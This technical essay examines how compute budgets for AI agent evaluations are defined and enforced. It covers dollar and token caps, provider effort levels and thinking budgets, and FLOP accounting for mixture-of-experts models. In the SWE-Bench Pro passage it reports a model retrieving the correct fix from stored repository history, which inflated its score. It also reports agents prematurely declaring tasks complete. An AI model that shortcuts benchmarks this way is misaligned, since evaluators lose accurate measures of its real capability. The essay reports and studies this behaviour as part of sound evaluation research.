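An evaluator could use a price index to keep the value of a dollar cap constant, as governments do with pensions and tax thresholds, but choosing the index is difficult. Over two years, an index that follows the same models, such as the one with a 7 percent annual fall, would lower a $10 cap to $8.70. Zhu's index for constant capability would lower it to $3.60. Gundlach and colleagues' rate for GPQA Diamond would lower it to 35 cents, and Epoch AI's rate, a 13-fold fall per year, would lower it to 6 cents.

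Indexes that adjust for capability also depend on the benchmarks behind them. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale behaved differently for older and newer models, which may mean the test questions had leaked into training data. Removing these six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one statistical method it reduced the estimated annual price fall from 59 to 32 percent.

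Such an index also moves in jumps. Zhu's fell by about a fifth in September 2025, and he attributes 43 percent of that change to one small model, GPT-5 nano. An evaluator following the index would have cut every agent's budget by a fifth in one month, even for agents whose own prices had not changed. Some movements may have little to do with technology. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity are selling tokens below cost to win customers. If so, an index would partly track a price war that may end.

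Fixed reference prices avoid the jumps. The evaluator applies the price list from one date to every later run, so discounts, subscriptions and differences between hosts no longer affect the cap. The budget is then, in effect, a weighted token count, with a separate weight for each model and type of token. This works well for models on the original list, but a new model needs a new entry. If the evaluator uses the launch price, which is the obvious choice, a developer who launches a model cheaply to gain customers gets a larger token allowance for as long as the list is in use. A new tokenizer can also raise the cost of the same text even if the price per token stays the same, as happened with Claude Opus 4.7.

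A cap based on the hourly cost of a named chip is closer to the physical resources. At the $2 hourly rate Erdil assumes, $10 rents an H100 for five hours. Hardware prices fall more slowly than token prices. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a fixed level of chip performance falls 30 percent per year, so after two years $10 would buy about twice as much arithmetic. Stating the cap as five H100-hours removes that change.

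An agent can still come to do more work in those chip-hours. Epoch AI's growth figures, cited earlier, imply about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of computing capacity after one year. Like other limits on hardware, chip-hours suit only those who control the machines, such as a company with its own servers and no invoice for their use.

Buyers need none of these corrections when making a purchasing decision, because they will pay current prices. For comparisons over several years, fixed reference prices are probably the most practical, provided the evaluator also publishes the number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens and any tool charges. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts for this reason and built a web page where readers can enter their own prices.

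Evaluators can easily recalculate the cost of a finished run, but they can't tell from that how the agent would have done under a different cap. If prices halve, an agent that stopped at $10 could have continued for roughly twice as long, but its records don't cover that extra work. Evaluators can avoid this problem by tracking spending during longer runs, as AISI tracked tokens.

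## The case for several limits at once

An evaluator who tracks an agent's spending during a long run can also log its tokens and elapsed time, and report the result against all three. In June 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that reporting a score against any one of them would already be a large improvement. He made this argument in an essay and a conference talk, both called *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

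In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview about the essay, Brown says that GPT-5.5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, but that the older model had thought for much longer at maximum settings. Letting both run until their scores stop rising isn't practical, because current models in a good harness can keep improving for weeks and OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. Brown therefore wants either a stated budget for each benchmark or a graph of score against compute, and he accepts tokens, cost or time as the measure.

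Brown's own examples show what time, dollars and tokens each leave out. In his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), he notes that parallel attempts finish sooner than one long chain of reasoning but use compute less efficiently, so a graph against time doesn't show the extra compute. He also estimates that each new release cuts the cost of a result like OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, by a factor of 10 to 100, so the same dollar limit allows more with each release. Tokens are a problem for systems that route work among several models. Brown wants to test these systems against a single model with the same compute, but equal tokens don't mean equal compute if the models differ in size.

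Brown would still accept any of the three because a table of single scores hides more than any of them does. A developer can publish the score for the best of five answers, and readers won't see the extra work. Brown says researchers usually agree with him but keep publishing such tables because everyone expects them. His slides say that safety evaluators typically spend less than $100, whereas a state could spend $10 million. This 100,000-fold gap is far larger than most of the distortions that come from choosing one unit over another.

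A graph can leave the choice of unit open, since anyone with the logs can redraw it, but a hard cap can't.

### Four caps that scale together

One solution is to set several caps and stop at whichever the run reaches first. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, did this when they compared ways of spending extra computation on 350 tasks. Five low-priced models either answered once or used a method with two or four times the budget, such as choosing among several answers or criticising and revising one. The rule for tokens is

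τ(c₁) + τ(c₂) + … + τ(c_T) ≤ m × B,

where τ(c) is the number of reasoning and answer tokens in call c, B is the budget for a single answer and m is 1, 2 or 4. The calls that select or criticise answers count too. Five of the eleven earlier studies that Yang and colleagues list left selection calls out of the budget. Those eleven studies set their budgets in tokens, FLOPs, samples, model calls or dollars, and none used time.

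The caps on calls and time grow by the same factor m. The table gives their values for a single answer. The last column, calculated from the caps, is the speed at which a model would run out of tokens and time at the same moment.

| Task | Output tokens | Model calls | Tool calls | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 131,072 | 16 | none set | 2 hours | 18 |
| Programming | 131,072 | 64 | 128 | 2 hours | 18 |
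| Workflows in simulated apps | 393,216 | 48 | 64 | 1 hour | 109 |
| Command-line tasks | 393,216 | 128 | 256 | 8 hours | 14 |

A model that generates 50 tokens per second would reach the token cap first on mathematics and the time cap first on app workflows, unless it ran out of calls before either. Multiplying every cap by the same factor keeps the ratios between them constant, so a larger budget doesn't change which limit a single chain of work reaches first. But four attempts run in parallel can produce tokens up to four times as fast, so they need little of the extra time when every cap is quadrupled.

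Yang and colleagues call the caps "maximum allowances", and actual use varied widely. On mathematics with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, choosing among three answers cost 3.4 times as much as producing a single answer, while revising one answer cost 1.9 times as much. Both methods had four times the single-answer budget, but revision ends early if the model finds no fault in its first answer. Under the same caps, a single answer in mathematics cost an average of $0.026 with GPT-OSS-120B and $0.175 with GLM-5. Because the caps limited what each system could use but did not equalize actual use, the study also reports the tokens and dollars used.

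### One converted unit

Another solution is a single cap on a quantity that already adjusts for differences between models. Researchers who compare unusual designs have worked out most of the accounting. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts the parameters a model uses in one forward pass, including looped layers each time they run and only the experts chosen for that token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) multiplies a similar count by two to get the FLOPs per token. Applied to a whole task, this gives

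C = 2 × Σ T × (F + r × G),

where the sum runs over every model the system calls. T is the number of tokens a model processes, F is its active parameters in layers that run once per token, G is its active parameters in looped layers, and r is the number of times the loop runs. For a model without loops, r is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual 2N per token. Dividing C by the FLOPs for one token on a reference model converts the result back into tokens.

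The formula separates F from G because cost doesn't grow in proportion to the number of loops. In *LoopMTP* (2026), a model with three loops needed about 2.5 times the FLOPs of an ordinary model of the same size, and one with nine loops needed about 7 times. Some of the work, such as turning the final internal state into a choice of token, happens only once, however many loops the model runs.

A converted cap can cover a system that switches between models. *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that picks a model for each token while keeping total FLOPs within one budget. The paper assumes each model already has the preceding text in its cache. In practice, a model that takes over must first process that text, and the formula would include those tokens in T.

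To apply the formula, an evaluator needs these facts from the provider:

- the active parameters in ordinary and in looped layers, and whether the figures include the tables that convert tokens to and from internal numbers
- the number of loops, or a log of them if it varies from token to token
- the tokens each model processed, including hidden reasoning, with cached input listed separately
- every model that took part, including any that routed requests or summarised the history

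Like the 2N rule, the formula leaves out attention. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attention layers differ between models. The provider would therefore also have to disclose the layers' design and the context length at each step. Du and colleagues could take the design from published specifications because they measured open-weight models, but an outsider may be unable to check the figures for a closed model.

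Like any FLOP count, C also ignores memory. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones, and had to match total parameters and KV cache size as well as FLOPs per token.

### One task, two systems

Suppose two systems attempt the same task. System A is a dense 70-billion-parameter model that generates 50 tokens per second and needs 250,000 tokens to finish. System B is a mixture-of-experts model that generates 150 tokens per second and needs 350,000 tokens. For each token, it uses 4 billion parameters once and 6 billion parameters four times, so it counts as 28 billion parameters in the formula. The example ignores input, attention and tools to keep the arithmetic simple.

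| Limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tokens and 1 hour | fails: time runs out at 180,000 tokens | fails: tokens run out after 33 minutes |
| The same, with A on a host twice as fast | succeeds after 42 minutes | fails as before |
| 2.52 × 10^16 FLOPs, with no other limit | fails at 180,000 tokens | succeeds after 39 minutes |

In the first row, a different limit stops each system. Both get the same terms, so the comparison is fair for a customer who is choosing between these two services and needs an answer within the hour. It is not a fair comparison of the models, because A fails due to its slow host. The second row shows that A would win on a faster host with no change to the model.

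The FLOP cap in the third row equals what A used in its hour. It removes the host's influence, and B wins because it needs less arithmetic to finish. But the result depends on the weight of 28 billion. An evaluator who knew B's 10 billion active parameters but not its loops would have allowed it 1.26 million tokens instead of 450,000. The cap also doesn't limit how long B takes, which matters to anyone waiting for the answer.

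*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on twelve research problems, limiting each run to one hour, 1 million tokens and 200 messages. The time limit affected 15 of 36 runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2 of 36 by Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers note that slow responses from the provider also use up the hour. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had the highest average on the particle-physics problems, and nobody knows how much higher it would have scored with more time.

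### Objections and replies

Combining limits gives the evaluator more numbers to choose, and each choice can favour one system over another. Yang and colleagues needed fifteen caps for four kinds of task. Scaling all the caps by one factor leaves only one number to choose afterwards, though the starting values are still a matter of judgement. An evaluator can also choose one limit as the real constraint and set the others high enough to catch only faults. In that study, about 5 percent of requests to GLM-5 hung without returning an answer, a fault that a time limit would stop but a token cap would not.

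Some limits have no effect. Avanesyan and colleagues capped runs at 200 tool calls and 200 messages, but every tool call adds messages, so a run would always reach the message limit first. A redundant cap doesn't change the results, but it makes a test look more constrained than it is. Evaluators can drop it or publish how often each limit ended a run. They can spot some redundant caps in advance by dividing the token cap by the time cap, as in the table above, and comparing the result with the models' speeds.

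The objection about reporting is more serious. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search a person's files, tested agents under different kinds of limit. Command-line agents had caps on tool use and time, while ChatGPT's agent mode ran under whatever limits the product imposed. Evaluators also disagree about how to score a run that hits a limit. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) caps both tool calls and output tokens, for example at 2 calls and 200 tokens, and counts a run that exceeds either cap as a failure. Avanesyan and colleagues grade whatever the agent has submitted by the deadline. Yang and colleagues grade the state in which the agent leaves its environment, and six of their runs passed after hitting a limit, though all six would have failed under the search-agent paper's rule.

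Evaluators can deal with most of this by publishing the scoring rule and, for each run, the tokens, time and money it used and the limit that stopped it. Readers can then draw Brown's graph against whichever quantity matters to them.

Several limits also make it harder for an agent to pace itself. *Agent in a Bottle* lets agents check their remaining time and tokens whenever they like, but using both figures well takes skill. The agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) learned to manage tokens, tool calls or steps, but only one at a time, and a strict budget still needs a cutoff, according to the paper. A low score under combined limits may therefore partly reflect poor planning.

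An evaluator can test whether a limit lowered a model's score by loosening it and running the task again. In a pilot for their benchmark, Avanesyan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro build a classifier for particle-collision data, first under the usual limits and then with 2.5 hours, 2 million tokens and 500 messages. At low effort, the average score stayed at about 0.80. At high effort, it rose from 0.84 to 0.94, and the worst of three runs rose from 0.65 to 0.94. The usual limits therefore probably lowered the model's score only at high effort. Because the pilot had three runs per setting and loosened every limit together, its results don't show which limit was responsible. An evaluator could find out by loosening them one at a time.

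## Whether the budgets in today's products are limits or hints

A harness enforced the limits in that pilot by stopping the run. Customers who call a model through its provider can also use four kinds of settings that the provider builds in.

| Setting | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output length | reasoning and answer in one request | the server stops the model |
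| Thinking budget | reasoning before and between answers | the model may go over |
| Effort setting (low, medium, high and so on) | how much the model works in general | the setting states no limit |
| Task budget | all new text in one task, including tool results | the model may go over |

Only the maximum output length is a hard cap. Buyers could easily mistake the other settings for hard caps, because companies promote them as a way to manage costs. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model launched with a choice of effort levels as business customers were increasingly worried about their AI bills.

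### A hard stop for one request

Anthropic's max_tokens setting limits the output of each request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the limit covers thinking and answer together, and Claude never generates past it. But an agent makes many requests, each with its own max_tokens. With max_tokens at 128,000, the 50-call agent from the earlier example could write up to 6.4 million tokens, 64 times what it actually writes. A harness can cap output for the whole task by lowering max_tokens before each request to what remains of the total. This doesn't limit input, so the harness has to count that separately.

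OpenAI's equivalent, max_output_tokens, also covers hidden reasoning. A model that reaches this limit while still reasoning returns no visible answer, but the customer pays for the reasoning anyway. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its models.

Cutting a model off can be worse than not letting it reason at all. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. It scored 56.9 percent with reasoning and 93.1 percent without it under the same limit. When reasoning, it finished within the limit in 37.4 percent of attempts. It was right in 99.0 percent of those and in 31.8 percent of the attempts that were cut off. Part of that gap arises because the model finishes sooner on easier problems, so the comparison with no reasoning is fairer.

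A server can avoid this by limiting only the reasoning and leaving room for the answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes how to do this on a model whose weights are available. A small program counts the reasoning tokens and, when the count reaches the budget, sets the score of every possible next token to minus infinity, except for the marker that ends the reasoning. The model must then produce that marker and answer with whatever it has worked out so far. An exact thinking limit is easy to build, but the best-known commercial versions were looser.

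### From numbers to levels

Google introduced a numeric setting, thinkingBudget, with its Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts any value from 128 to 32,768 tokens, or −1 to let the model adjust the amount to the request. Google warns that a model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget, depending on the prompt. Older Claude models have a similar setting with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. *Extended thinking* (2026), part of AWS's documentation for Claude, describes this number as the maximum Claude may use for reasoning, but also as "a target rather than a strict limit".

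Google replaced the numeric budget with levels when it released Gemini 3. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) wrote in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* that the model treats these levels as "relative guidelines" rather than strict token guarantees. Google's current guide lists four levels, from minimal to high, though not every model supports all four. Even the minimal level doesn't guarantee that a model won't reason. Gemini 3 models still accept a numeric budget, but Google warns that it may give unexpected results with Gemini 3 Pro.

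Anthropic has moved in the same direction. By July 2026, its documentation called the numeric thinking budget a legacy setting and recommended the effort setting as the main way to control thinking. Customers lost a stated amount, but neither company had promised that a model would stay within it.

### What an effort level fixes

Anthropic's *Effort* calls Claude's effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything Claude writes, so an agent at low effort also tends to make fewer and shorter tool calls. The highest level, max, puts no constraint on token use. OpenAI says that its effort setting guides how much a model thinks, and that models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any level. OpenAI also offers a pro mode, which does more work at the same effort level, and charges for the extra tokens. Two requests at high effort can therefore differ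 greatly in cost if only one uses pro mode.

The levels also change from model to model. Anthropic says a level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Sonnet 5, and tells customers to retest their settings. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so software that leaves the setting blank drops a level when it switches to the newer model. Intermediaries can change a level too. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many providers, translates effort for each model and may lower max to xhigh, the next level down.

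*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) gives an idea of how much effort levels differ between models. On its language task, no model's average reasoning got shorter as the effort level rose, but the peaks ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 at max to 7,611 for GPT-5.2 at xhigh. The tokenizer differences described earlier are far too small to explain a sevenfold gap.

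Even the cost of one effort level on one model can be hard to measure. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty competition mathematics problems, five times each with effort set to high and five times with the setting left blank. Anthropic says these are equivalent because high is the default, but the requests that specified high cost about 15 percent more on average, and Moon found no clear difference in accuracy. If the documentation is right, the difference in cost came from chance or from some detail of the set-up, such as sending the high request first in every pair. An evaluator who saw a 15 percent difference between two different effort levels would have to rule out the same explanations.

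Averages can also hide rare, very long runs. In June 2026, a developer posted a log of 391 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash on Google's forum, under a title beginning *thinkingLevel* (2026). Most calls used between 700 and 2,000 thinking tokens, but 36 used more than 60,000. Forty calls accounted for 90 percent of the thinking tokens. The developer once asked for a single web address in a 42-token prompt at the low thinking level, and the model used 63,853 thinking tokens without producing an answer. This is one user's report, and the post is inconsistent about whether every call used the low level. A second user replied with nine calls to a different Gemini model at low, two of which used about 62,900 tokens. At medium, none of the nine exceeded 1,400.

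### A countdown for a whole task

Anthropic's task budget comes closest to a per-task cap because it covers all the requests Claude makes in response to one user message. The server adds a running count of the remaining tokens to the conversation, and Claude uses it to pace its work. *Task budgets* calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", since Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt.

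The documentation illustrates the count with a software security review that has a budget of 100,000 tokens and takes three requests. In the first, Claude writes 5,000 tokens of thinking and a command. The harness runs the command, adds 2,800 tokens of results and sends the whole history back. In the second, Claude writes another 4,000 tokens, including a second command, which returns 1,200 tokens. In the third, it writes a 6,000-token report.

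| Request | Tokens sent to Claude | Tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 7,800 | 2,800 + 4,000 = 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 1,200 + 6,000 = 7,200 | 81,000 |
| Total | 20,820 | 19,000 | |

The count includes each tool result and each piece of Claude's output once, no matter how often the harness resends it. Under a cap on all input and output, the same review would use about 35,800 tokens. The gap widens with the number of requests. The 50-call agent uses 100,000 tokens by the first count and 2.55 million by the second.

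The count also depends on how the harness manages the conversation. A new user message without tool results starts a fresh budget, so a person or program that replies "Continue" whenever Claude stops can keep extending the task. At present, earlier history still counts against the new budget while it remains in the conversation, which reduces the extension. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary, it has to report how many tokens the removed messages used, because the server has no other record of them.

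Claude may also decline a task, sharply reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The example given is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the minimum allowed, for several hours of programming. A low score under a small budget may therefore mean that Claude judged the work impossible to finish within it, not that it lacked the skill. Anthropic recommends first measuring token use without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, the level that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

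### How well models keep to a budget

Verma tested the simplest kind of advisory budget, a number in the prompt. Two Qwen3 models were asked to solve school mathematics problems while keeping their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model used 433 tokens when the budget was 256, an overrun of 69 percent, and 735 when it was 1,024. Both models tended toward a length that depended on the problem, and accuracy was about the same at every budget. The problems were easy for these models, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about harder work.

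Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set the budget through software instead. He gave models 30 short business decisions, requested a ceiling on thinking tokens through OpenRouter and recorded how many tokens each call used. The table shows the averages.

| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
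| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

No Claude call exceeded its ceiling. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converted the number into an effort level, and three different ceilings produced almost the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79 percent of calls and Qwen3 in 52 percent, and thinking could not be turned off for either. OpenRouter or the companies hosting the models may be responsible, since the program described above could have enforced the ceiling on either model. Whatever the cause, the number a customer entered acted as a ceiling, set an effort level or had little effect, depending on the model.

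Pacing a long task is harder than keeping one answer short. A countdown shows an agent how many tokens are left, but the agent still has to estimate how many it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models in four settings, including software repair and warehouse management. They recorded complete runs, then replayed them and, at each step, asked the model either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible. In software repair, the range contained the true figure 6.5 to 44.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and setting.

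The models were also slow to identify failing runs. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training a small model to estimate its needs helped only partly, as it still gave a correct range no more than 47 percent of the time.

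In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents could check their remaining budget at any time. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended because the budget ran out and 39 ended when the agent declared the task complete, sometimes far too soon. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. When the researchers let the agents continue past the budget, some did much better, but most still fell short for other reasons.

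### What levels gain and what they cost

The best argument for levels is that nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a problem needs. A fixed number that suits an average request cuts off the hard ones, causing the losses found in *The Coupling Tax*, and has no effect on the easy ones. With a level, the customer states a preference between quality and cost, and the model adjusts its reasoning to each request. Anthropic says this suits work that mixes trivial and complex requests. It probably also suits providers, who can change how much a new model reasons at each level without breaking customers' software.

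How well current models make that decision is less clear. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at their various effort levels on four benchmarks and looked at the tasks each model solved at every level. Extra effort gained nothing on these tasks, so a model that adapted well would have stopped early. But costs rose with effort, by up to 42 times. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an average of $0.27 per task on SWE-Bench Pro at low effort and $1.24 at xhigh, where it made almost twice as many calls. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a multiplier on computation than an upper bound.

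The lowest setting isn't always the cheapest either. On tasks it solved at every level, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort but 21.5 with reasoning turned off, which cost 4.58 times as much. Turning reasoning off reduced the work within each call, but the model had to re-read a growing history many more times.

Effort can also change an agent's method. In the original SWE-Bench Pro set-up, the software's stored history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Part of the apparent gain from more computation therefore came from looking up the fix.

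Levels can still save money for a customer who can reliably check results. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest level and repeated it at the highest only if the result failed a check. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. Including the cost of both attempts, the median saving was 41.5 percent on a set of science questions and 15.5 percent on the corrected software tasks. On command-line tasks, half the models cost more this way.

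Effort levels such as "high" are hard to compare across products because they have no unit. Evaluators can correct a token budget for the tokenizer, but they can't correct a level in the same way, since developers build levels differently. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3 enforces its thinking budgets by interrupting the reasoning. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions, and the developer of Kimi K3 penalised runs that went over a token budget during training. Setting two models to "high" therefore doesn't give them the same budget. Sun and colleagues want providers to state what each level controls, including its token budget and the length of an agent's run. Until providers do so, an evaluator who wants equal budgets has to enforce a cap from outside, as AISI does with tokens, and report the effort level alongside it.

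Returning to numeric thinking budgets would not fully solve this, since those numbers were only targets. But it would give evaluators a stated amount to test against, and training like that in *L1* can help models keep closer to the budget.

### How to test whether a setting binds

One test is to tell the model one limit and enforce another. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) did this with agents that build circuit simulations. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, one model passed only 1 of 48 runs, typically because it used up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The researchers then raised the enforced limit to 230,000 but left 115,000 in the instructions, and all four runs passed, compared with 1 of 8 on the same two tasks under the lower limit. Four runs are very few, but they suggest that the enforced limit decided the outcome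 and the stated one had little effect.

To test an advisory setting, an evaluator needs tasks on which the model would use far more than the budget without one. The evaluator then runs the tasks with several stated budgets and sets any enforced limit well above the largest. If no run exceeds its budget and many end just below it, the setting acts as a limit. If token use falls with the budget but some runs go over, it is a hint. If token use stays the same, the setting has no effect. Kraishan's business questions could not show whether a ceiling of 8,192 tokens would have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model averaged only 620 tokens under it.

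The evaluator has to look at the longest runs as well as the average, which takes many repetitions. In the Gemini developer's log, about 9 percent of calls used more than 60,000 thinking tokens. At that rate, a test of ten calls would include no such call 38 percent of the time, and a test of fifty would include none less than 1 percent of the time. If 300 independent runs produce no overrun, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that the true overrun rate is below 1 percent.

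An effort level can't pass or fail this test because it has no number to exceed. The evaluator can only measure how many tokens a model uses at each level on a given set of tasks, and has to repeat this whenever the provider releases a new model.

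## How much computation one token stands for: model size and mixture-of-experts

Even a strictly enforced token cap allows more computation on a larger model. The table applies the usual estimate of 2N FLOPs per token, which excludes attention, to the earlier example of 100,000 tokens. The last column assumes two bytes per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOPs for 100,000 tokens | Memory for the weights |
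|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^15 | 16 GB |
| Dense, large | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^16 | 140 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^15 | 1,342 GB |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these sizes for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model stores almost ten times as many parameters as the 70-billion model but needs about half the arithmetic per token. An evaluator who put its total parameters into the formula would get 1.3 × 10^17 FLOPs, 18 times too many.

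### How a model chooses its experts

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that selects among them. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, describe the most common procedure:

1. After attention, the router takes the token's internal state, a list of numbers, and calculates a score for each expert.
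2. It activates a fixed number of experts, those with the highest scores.
3. Each active expert processes the state separately.
4. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores, and passes the result on.

The next layer has its own router and experts, so the selection starts again there, and it starts again for every token.

In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists about 11.5 billion parameters for such a layer, nearly all of them in the experts, and 44 million for each expert. A token uses nine experts and attention, which together have about 0.58 billion parameters, or 5 percent of the layer. The router has fewer than 2 million parameters, so choosing the experts takes very little arithmetic.

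Without a correction, routers learn to send most tokens to a few experts. Developers prevent this during training by penalising uneven use or by adjusting the router's scores. Small numerical changes can alter which experts the router selects. Verma found that quantizing one model changed the top-scoring expert in 31 percent of cases. The number of experts per token stayed the same, so a FLOP count based on the model's design would not change.

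### Why arithmetic and memory come apart

A token skips most experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so its FLOPs depend only on the active parameters, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that training takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token for DeepSeek-V3 and about 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. DeepSeek-V3 does about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, although it stores 1.7 times as many parameters.

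The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total parameter count. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can predict which experts the next token will need, so all of them have to stay in memory. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone require seventeen 80-gigabyte H100s, compared with two for the dense 70-billion-parameter model.

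### How many experts a batch reads

For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of weights the chips read per pass, which largely sets decode speed, grows with the batch, since different requests need different experts. Erdil gives a formula for it. Let s be the ratio of all experts to active ones. If routing is even, a token skips any particular expert with probability 1 − 1/s. All b tokens in a batch skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b, so the expected share of experts that the chips read is

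1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

For DeepSeek-V3, s is 256/8 = 32. The table combines the formula with the parameter counts above, again at two bytes per parameter. Each request in the batch adds one token per pass, and every pass also reads the attention weights and shared experts.

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | DeepSeek-V3, read per pass | DeepSeek-V3, read per token | Dense 70-billion model, read per token |
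|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 75 GB | 75 GB | 140 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 870 GB | 27 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 128 | 98% | 1,320 GB | 10 GB | 1.1 GB |

With a single request, DeepSeek-V3 reads about half as much weight data as the dense model and can generate tokens faster. In Erdil's full model, the top speeds are 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 189 for Llama 3 70B, both with 8-bit weights. But with just three requests in the batch, DeepSeek-V3 reads more per pass than the dense model, and with 128 it reads about nine times as much. This is because each new request brings in more experts until nearly all are in use, while the dense model reads the same weights for any number of requests.

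The advantage returns at very large batches, where arithmetic becomes the limit. DeepSeek-V3 does one-eighteenth as much arithmetic per stored parameter as a dense model, so on H100s it reaches that limit at about 5,400 requests instead of the roughly 300 given earlier. Above roughly 2,900 requests, it already uses less chip time per token than the dense model does at any batch size.

Providers may prefer smaller, faster batches. In Erdil's full model, using the trade-off between speed and price that fits the 2024 market, DeepSeek-V3 runs 247 requests per batch on 54 chips, at 116 tokens per second and $1.10 per million tokens. Llama 3 70B runs at 107 tokens per second and $0.27 per million. At similar speed, DeepSeek-V3 costs about four times as much per token, even though it does about half the arithmetic.

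The formula is an approximation, since real routing is neither perfectly even nor independent between tokens. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 tokens use 62 and 95 percent of all experts. No single value of s fits both figures, because under the formula 62 percent at 32 tokens implies about 86 percent at 64. Decode time is easier to predict from the number of experts read. *BASE* (2026) found that it rose almost linearly as that number went from 4 to 32, on three model designs. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) explains that once the chips have fetched an expert, processing more tokens with it takes almost no extra time.

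All three papers propose limiting the number of experts that a batch uses. If providers adopt this, the experts that process a user's token will depend partly on the other requests in the batch. A prompt could then be processed slightly differently at busy and quiet hours, even under the same token or FLOP cap.

### Measured speeds

Verma compared two Qwen3 models, each on one H100. The mixture-of-experts model has 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion, and the dense model has 4 billion.

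| | Mixture-of-experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 4,618 | 12,767 |
| GPU memory | about 70 GB | about 17 GB |
| Score on 256 school mathematics problems | 93.75% | 92.58% |

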